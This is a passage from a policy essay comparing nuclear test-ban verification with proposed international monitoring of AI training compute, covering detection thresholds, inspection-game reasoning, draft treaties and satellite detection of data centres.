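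The first public statement was less firm under questioning. Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, the agency's head, said in his prepared speech that Russia's testing would help it improve its weapons. When asked to explain, he said that Russian facilities had the capacity to operate at something other than zero yield, according to Heinrichs, in *The Arms Control Landscape ft. DIA Lt. Gen. Robert P. Ashley, Jr*. Having that capacity does not mean Russia had used it. Two weeks later, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *DIA Statement on Lt. Gen. Ashley's Remarks at Hudson Institute* (2019) stated explicitly that Russia had conducted nuclear tests that created yield.

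Kimball (2019), in *U.S. Questions Russian CTBT Compliance*, called Ashley's allegation a significant shift from recent American assessments. But a bipartisan American commission had already written in 2009 that Russia was apparently conducting low-yield tests.

Part of the dispute may be about definitions, because the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. *Russia Likely Conducting Low-Yield Nuclear Weapons Tests, Intel Chief Says* (Dodge, 2019) describes this as one of the major flaws that led the Senate to reject the treaty. Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian atomic energy minister, said in 1999 that Russia would conduct "hydronuclear" experiments, which release very little nuclear energy. But in 2017 Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, co-wrote an essay stating that the treaty bans any nuclear explosion "whatever the yield". That essay would make it hard for Russia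 to argue now that its interpretation had always allowed small explosions.

Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, said in November 2026 that Moscow was observing its moratorium and would respond if the United States tested, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Like China's denials, this is weak evidence of compliance. But in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Kimball stresses that nobody has independently confirmed the American accusations. The United States has published its conclusions but not the evidence others would need to check them.

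The open evidence Schneider collects mostly shows Russian officials and scientists discussing hydronuclear experiments. One retired general wrote that a series in 1994 and 1995, before the treaty, had a total yield equal to 10 kilograms of TNT. The National Research Council's formula gives an explosion of that size a magnitude of about −0.5, more than three units below what stations at regional distances can detect.

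If Russia has carried out such experiments, the missing stations are not the reason. All 32 of Russia's facilities are certified, and sensitive stations in Norway and on Spitsbergen help monitor its Arctic test site. If true, the allegations would therefore show that even a complete network cannot deter tests this small, but not that the network fails to deter larger ones.

### What Floyd admitted in April 2026

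According to Abdulla, Floyd told reporters in New York on 29 April 2026 that the CTBTO was "way less confident" of detecting explosions below 500 tonnes. Floyd said his organisation needed to do more to convince governments that any test would be detected.

Anyone planning a test would already have known this, because seismologists had published detection thresholds for years and Floyd had given the 500-tonne figure in February. In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (Floyd, 2026), he told the Conference on Disarmament that the network records extremely small events but cannot always identify their cause with confidence. He argued that negotiators had never meant the network to work alone. Confidence-building measures, consultations and on-site inspections were supposed to deal with smaller explosions, but none is formally available yet.

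The admission probably did little harm to deterrence, because a competent weapons laboratory could already estimate the detection limit. Openness about the limit also makes the claim to detect larger explosions more believable. The admission may have mattered more to politicians who had assumed the network would catch everything. Floyd said in February that the technology to improve the network exists, at a cost.

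### Why a lack of detected tests proves little

Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests in the half-century before 1996 and have announced about ten since. Supporters of the treaty often cite this record, but it does not show how much of the decline is due to fear of detection.

The two largest testers stopped before the network existed. Protests in Kazakhstan helped push the Soviet Union into a moratorium in October 1991, and the United States carried out its last test in September 1992, shortly before Congress imposed a moratorium. The directors of the American weapons laboratories have since judged explosive tests unnecessary for keeping the arsenal reliable, so the United States has a reason not to test even if it could do so undetected.

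India, Pakistan and North Korea tested openly after 1996. A country that wants to demonstrate its weapons benefits from being detected, so a better network would not discourage it. North Korea's six tests show that the network can detect explosions, but they do not count as failures to deter secret testing.

Some secret tests may also have gone undetected. If a country carried out three small tests, each with a 20% chance of detection, the network would have a 51% chance of missing all of them. A careful tester would also choose conditions that made detection less likely. Thirty years without a detected secret test is strong evidence against secret multi-kiloton tests, but weak evidence against tests of a few tonnes.

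Direct evidence of deterrence would have to come from inside a government, such as records showing that leaders wanted to test secretly but decided not to because they expected to be caught.

### Should the gaps be public?

Inspection games are mathematical models of a contest between an inspector and someone who may break the rules. According to Avenhaus, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious studies of these games for arms control in the early 1960s. In these models, secrecy sometimes helps, but an inspector can also gain by announcing a strategy in advance.

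Suppose the chance of detection is 40% in one region and 10% in another, and a 20% chance is enough to deter a test. A tester who does not know which region is which faces an average chance of 25%, and so is deterred from testing in either. If the inspector publishes the figures, the tester uses the weaker region. But secrecy is worse than publication if the chances are 25% and 5%. The average is then only 15%, so the tester would be willing to test in either region, whereas publication would deter a test in the stronger one.

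In practice, the CTBTO has little choice but to be open about the gaps. The treaty lists the stations, signatories receive their data, and a host country knows when its own stations stop sending data. Keeping the gaps secret would mostly hide them from the public and from governments that might help to fill them. Short outages are a harder case, because a live map of detection thresholds could help a tester choose when to test. Even so, any signatory with competent seismologists could work out much of that map from the data it receives.

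An announcement works differently, by showing the tester what the inspector will do. In Avenhaus's model with false alarms, an inspector can secure full compliance by credibly committing to always check and announcing how readily the evidence will trigger an alarm, but not by deciding each time whether to check. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) describes this commitment as making the inspector the leader in the game. A permanent network that publishes its methods comes close to such a commitment on detection, but governments have made no similar commitment to punish a tester.

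The inspector can also announce a rule without revealing when or where it will apply. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover. With one inspection for ten months and a penalty four times the gain from cheating, the inspector should check in the first month with probability 1 in 14, rising each month that the inspection remains unused. If the inspector commits to this random schedule, the other side complies while an inspection remains but may cheat once it sees that none is left.

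For test-ban monitoring, this suggests publishing the permanent gaps while keeping some additional monitoring unpredictable. Governments could move mobile xenon samplers without notice to countries that agree to host them, or vary which areas their satellites observe. In October 2026 the United States publicised an experiment meant to improve its ability to recognise decoupled nuclear tests, in which it imitated one by setting off conventional explosives in a tunnel (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Announcing the work tells potential testers that decoupling is becoming riskier, without revealing exactly how much the United States can now detect.

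## AI compute monitoring: the countries and data centres it would not see

No international agreement yet limits the computing behind advanced AI, but researchers have drafted treaties and studied how governments could check compliance. A monitoring system would probably find the largest data centres, even in countries that refused to join. It would miss many small ones, and it would reveal little about what the computers were doing in countries outside the agreement. When a seismic station is missing, stations in other countries can often record the same explosion. Computation sends out no signal that crosses borders, so monitoring from other countries could not make up for an unseen data centre in the same way.

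### Why the proposals count chips

Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose limiting the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They would rather limit what the model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Inspectors can estimate the number of operations from the number of chips and how long they run.

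Chips are also easier to account for than the other things an AI developer needs. Researchers can copy an algorithm in seconds, and electricity has many other uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, describes an approach based on accounting for compute, in which governments would try to match all large-scale use of AI chips to activities that the rules allow.

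Researchers usually count chips in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and a chip that performs twice as many operations a second as an H100 counts as two.

### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards AI much smarter than people as a threat to human survival. Their draft treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is low enough that it would have ruled out the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

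Owners would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared facility. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing, using cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. Members would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

Both the United States and China would have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might catch up within a couple of years. The two countries would start as the only members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus. The draft has no equivalent of the CTBT's list of 44 states that must ratify, so no third country could keep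 it from taking effect.

In exchange, each of the two gets a veto. Either could block a short-notice inspection, even of a site on its own territory, which no state could do alone under the CTBT. The draft partly compensates by having both countries use their own intelligence services for verification. They would also receive everything the treaty's technical body learned. The draft doesn't promise other members this full access, so they would get less from the system than CTBT signatories get from the IDC.

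Countries that stayed outside the draft agreement would face much more pressure than the CTBT puts on any country. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines for making them, and would monitor any computing power they rented from members' data centres. Sanctions and visa bans could follow. If there were credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence, the draft would allow cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. A member that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters.

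This is a thorough answer to holdouts, but governments are unlikely to accept it soon. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist. A threat to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country would be hard to believe.

### What the verification studies add

In their RAND paper, Baker and colleagues examine how members could check on each other, but leave open who should do the checking and how to punish violations. They cover only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Monitors would have to establish that declared uses follow the rules, that known data centres have no undeclared uses, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator would try to evade whichever of these checks was weakest.

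One proposal describes six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the necessary hardware. The first three layers also need access to the chips, which a country outside the agreement would probably refuse. National intelligence may work without that country's consent, so it is the main layer that could still detect activity there.

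*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including the MIRI draft and the RAND paper. (A GPU is the most common type of AI chip.) A third is *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It combines inspections of data centres and chip factories with a register of chip locations, satellite surveillance and protection for whistleblowers. A fourth, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, proposes a regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Members of the regime would audit data centres, track critical components and require cloud companies to check their customers' identities.

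The table shows some of the measures in these four proposals, mostly as Koopmanschap and Barten classify them.

| Measure | MIRI draft treaty | Al Ramiah and colleagues | RAND paper | Oxford study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on a training run | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | None set | None set |
| Inspectors at data centres | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tracking of chip production | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
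| Register of chip locations | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Satellite search for undeclared sites | Yes | Possible addition | Yes | Yes |
| Export controls on AI chips | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Limits on outsiders' cloud access | Yes | No | No | No |

The two proposals that set a limit on training also restrict chip sales to outsiders. The RAND and Oxford studies do not, probably because they concentrate on checking states that have already agreed to rules. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals focus more on monitoring known facilities than on finding unknown ones, even though they consider the search for hidden facilities the task most likely to fail.

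### How AI researchers use the test-ban precedent

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes the most direct use of the test-ban network. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most mental tasks.) It recommends that governments develop verification technology together, and cites the IMS and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested seismic methods for checking an earlier treaty limiting the size of underground tests. These examples support the claim that rivals can develop monitoring technology together while they compete. They are weaker evidence that every country will then install it, since the IMS is still incomplete after thirty years.

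Scher and colleagues discuss precedents for every article of their draft, but they cite the CTBT only once, for its clause on countries' own means of verification. They draw more on the IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities, and on the treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles. To show that a treaty can start with what monitors can see, they cite the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where tests were hard to detect.

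The IAEA is a more natural model for compute monitoring than the IMS. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on geoengineering, notes that most verification systems use audits or inspections to check what countries report about themselves, whereas the IMS detects explosions directly. Compute monitoring would mostly rely on inspectors checking owners' declarations of their chips. Only satellites and intelligence services would look for anything undeclared.

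### How much of the world's compute is visible

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, searches for large AI data centres using building permits, company documents and satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it has located facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or about 3 million. It has traced the ownership of 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it has not identified.

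The owners of the other 85% are not necessarily hiding them, because Epoch AI looked only for very large sites. A government could also order companies to report where their chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace the owners of many more chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is not very reassuring, because a million chips would be close to the capacity of the largest data centre in the world.

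Public records seem thinnest for China. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using compute without something like a rule requiring suppliers to identify their customers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a 2023 count of the world's data centres probably missed many Chinese ones.

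Small sites are hard to find in any country. In a test, software that recognises data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller sites in the sample. The main clue is the cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 chips needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual for a building of its size, but one with 1,000 chips can use the same equipment as many ordinary commercial buildings.

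Small data centres also far outnumber large ones. The 2023 count estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide were above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts. The MIRI draft would allow at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in any one country unless the Council agreed to more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspections as feasible today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

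The 10-megawatt figure may be too high or too low. It comes from one analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But it also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that it might be possible to hide even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though this would be difficult at the upper end.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Outsiders can learn a lot about a large data centre without the owner's cooperation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia, China, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. The Chinese company Huawei owns the chips. Satellite images show workers clearing the land in October 2023. Epoch AI judges that the first building was running by June 2025, partly because moving fan blades on the cooling towers left coloured streaks in the images.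 Two more buildings were running by August 2026.

The images show buildings and cooling equipment but not the chips inside, so Epoch AI also relies on company disclosures and local reports of how full the server racks are. If the racks were half as full as reported, the estimate of compute would be about twice the true figure. The images also cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one.

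*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) compares Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger had only about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, which implies that Colossus 2 had more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

The difference in power is smaller. Epoch AI estimated in September that Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts of power, so Horinger draws about 18% as much for 7% of the compute. Horinger needs about two and a half times as much electricity for the same work, which makes Chinese compute easier to see. A data centre with Huawei's chips would reach the 10-megawatt level at about 5,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 12,000 at the efficiency of Colossus 2. Satellites will therefore miss larger amounts of compute as chips become more efficient.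 The MIRI draft would restrict research into more efficient AI chips partly for this reason.

### Who did not sign the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), a declaration that France had organised. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

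The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Yet the two absent countries are the ones the MIRI draft treats as indispensable. If the six signatories set up a monitoring system by themselves, its inspectors could not visit Horinger or Colossus 2.

Staying out of the Paris Call is only weak evidence of how a country would respond to compute monitoring. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and warnings about serious incidents, but they did not agree to declare their chips. The United States and China might also prefer an agreement that lets them set the terms, as the MIRI draft would.

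### Two illustrative calculations

Suppose that 20% of the world's compute is in countries outside an agreement, and that monitors see 90% of the rest. They would then see 72% of the world's compute (0.8 × 0.9). The unseen 28% would be made up of the 20% outside the agreement and another 8% inside it.

In this example, perfect monitoring of the members would raise the total only to 80%. Bringing half of the outside compute into the agreement, with monitoring still at 90%, would raise it slightly more, to 81%. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because satellites and trade records would reveal some of the compute outside the agreement.

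Average coverage can still hide the most important gap, a group of unmonitored chips large enough to train a major AI model. Suppose 10,000 chips escape notice and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach a total of 10²⁶ in about 290 days. That total is roughly 30 times what was used to train DeepSeek-V3 and 100 times the MIRI draft's limit.

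Those 10,000 chips would be only 0.05% of the world's 20.2 million, so monitors could see 99.95% of all chips and still miss them. But millions of unseen chips would matter much less if they were scattered in groups of 16, because each group would need about 500 years to reach 10²⁶. The size of the largest unseen cluster therefore matters more than the average coverage. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

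The table extends the second example to other cluster sizes. The visibility column draws on the judgements of Koopmanschap and Barten and of Scher and colleagues.

| Chips in the cluster | Approximate power | Visibility from outside | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | High, and difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Fairly high without concealment | 3 days | 290 days |
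| 1,000 | 1 MW | Uncertain | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Low | 290 days | 79 years |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | Very low | 5 years | 500 years |

Whether a gap matters also depends on an agreement's limit on training compute. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would allow training runs of up to 10²⁷ operations. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to exceed that, so monitors might only need to find clusters of 100,000. To enforce a limit of 10²⁴, they would have to find clusters of about 100 chips, and satellites cannot distinguish a building with so few chips from ordinary commercial premises.

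The times are based on the assumption that separate clusters cannot work together. If operators could link many small ones efficiently, scattered chips would become more dangerous. The MIRI draft therefore counts chips on a fast network as one cluster and would restrict research into training across many sites.

### Where the test-ban comparison holds

Compute monitoring and test-ban monitoring both detect large violations better than small ones. The test-ban network can identify explosions above about 500 tonnes with some confidence, and satellites can find most data centres above about 10 megawatts. Anyone breaking the rules would try to stay below those levels. How much this mattered would depend partly on the penalty for getting caught.

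In both kinds of monitoring, detecting something is also easier than identifying it. Seismic data cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear, just as a satellite image of a data centre cannot show what its chips are computing. Air samples from another country can show that an explosion was nuclear, but to find out what a data centre is computing, monitors would usually need access to the chips or information from someone who works there.

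*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, whereas AI has no accepted method for showing that a system will be harmful before it does harm. This is a strong objection to any treaty that limits what AI models can do. It applies less to a limit on compute, because inspectors can count chips and measure power, but negotiators would still have the difficult task of deciding how much compute is dangerous.

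### Where the comparison fails

Seismic waves cross borders, so a country can refuse any part in the test-ban system and still be under observation, as North Korea was. A country that refused compute monitoring would escape cameras, meters and inspectors, and others would have to rely on satellites, trade records and spies. A compute agreement would therefore lose much more information than the test-ban network does when a country refuses to take part.

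Several seismic stations can detect the same explosion, so losing one of many barely lowers the chance of detection. But a camera in one data centre shows nothing about any other, so a data centre without monitoring would go entirely unseen unless satellites, sales records or informants revealed it.

Compute monitoring has a great advantage because the supply chain for chips is concentrated in a few companies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors, and three companies dominate production of the fast memory that AI chips need. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), recommend tracking the chips themselves because they doubt that monitors could find secret data centres. Test-ban monitors have no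 similar point in a supply chain where they could count every nuclear device before it reached a test site.

An agreement on compute most needs the countries where much of the supply chain is, including Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whereas a seismic network most needs hosts in regions with few other stations. Taiwan could not easily join a treaty led by China. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. Similarly, a country can host an IMS station without signing the CTBT.

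Tracking production would not find chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if monitors could follow every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began. Chips usually become outdated within a few years, so a hidden stock would gradually matter less. But the start of an agreement is when a distrustful government would have the most reason to hide some chips.

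China is also harder to control through export restrictions because it can make its own chips, although its output is small so far. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable fast memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Export controls could therefore limit a Chinese programme outside an agreement for some years, but they could not prevent one.

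Compute monitors would also have more time than test-ban monitors, who must detect an explosion that lasts a fraction of a second. At Horinger, 20 months passed between clearing the land and opening the first building, and the hidden cluster in the example would have to run for 290 days. During that time, satellites could take more pictures and employees could report what they knew. But if the warning came too late, the owners could already have copied the finished model elsewhere.

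The amount of compute worth detecting keeps shrinking, and this is the hardest difference from nuclear test monitoring to manage. A kiloton explosion produces the same seismic waves today as it did in 1996, and seismologists have become better at finding them. In AI, better training methods let developers reach the same results with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, about 370 chips could do in 290 days what 10,000 chips can do in that time now, and they would need less than half a megawatt.

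Monitors would then have to find clusters far too small for satellites to recognise, or governments would have to slow the improvement in training methods. The MIRI draft would do the second by banning some AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban, some aimed at covert projects. Scher and colleagues would rely largely on interviews with researchers, records of where they work and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Most of these methods need the local government's cooperation, which a country outside the agreement would have no duty to give.
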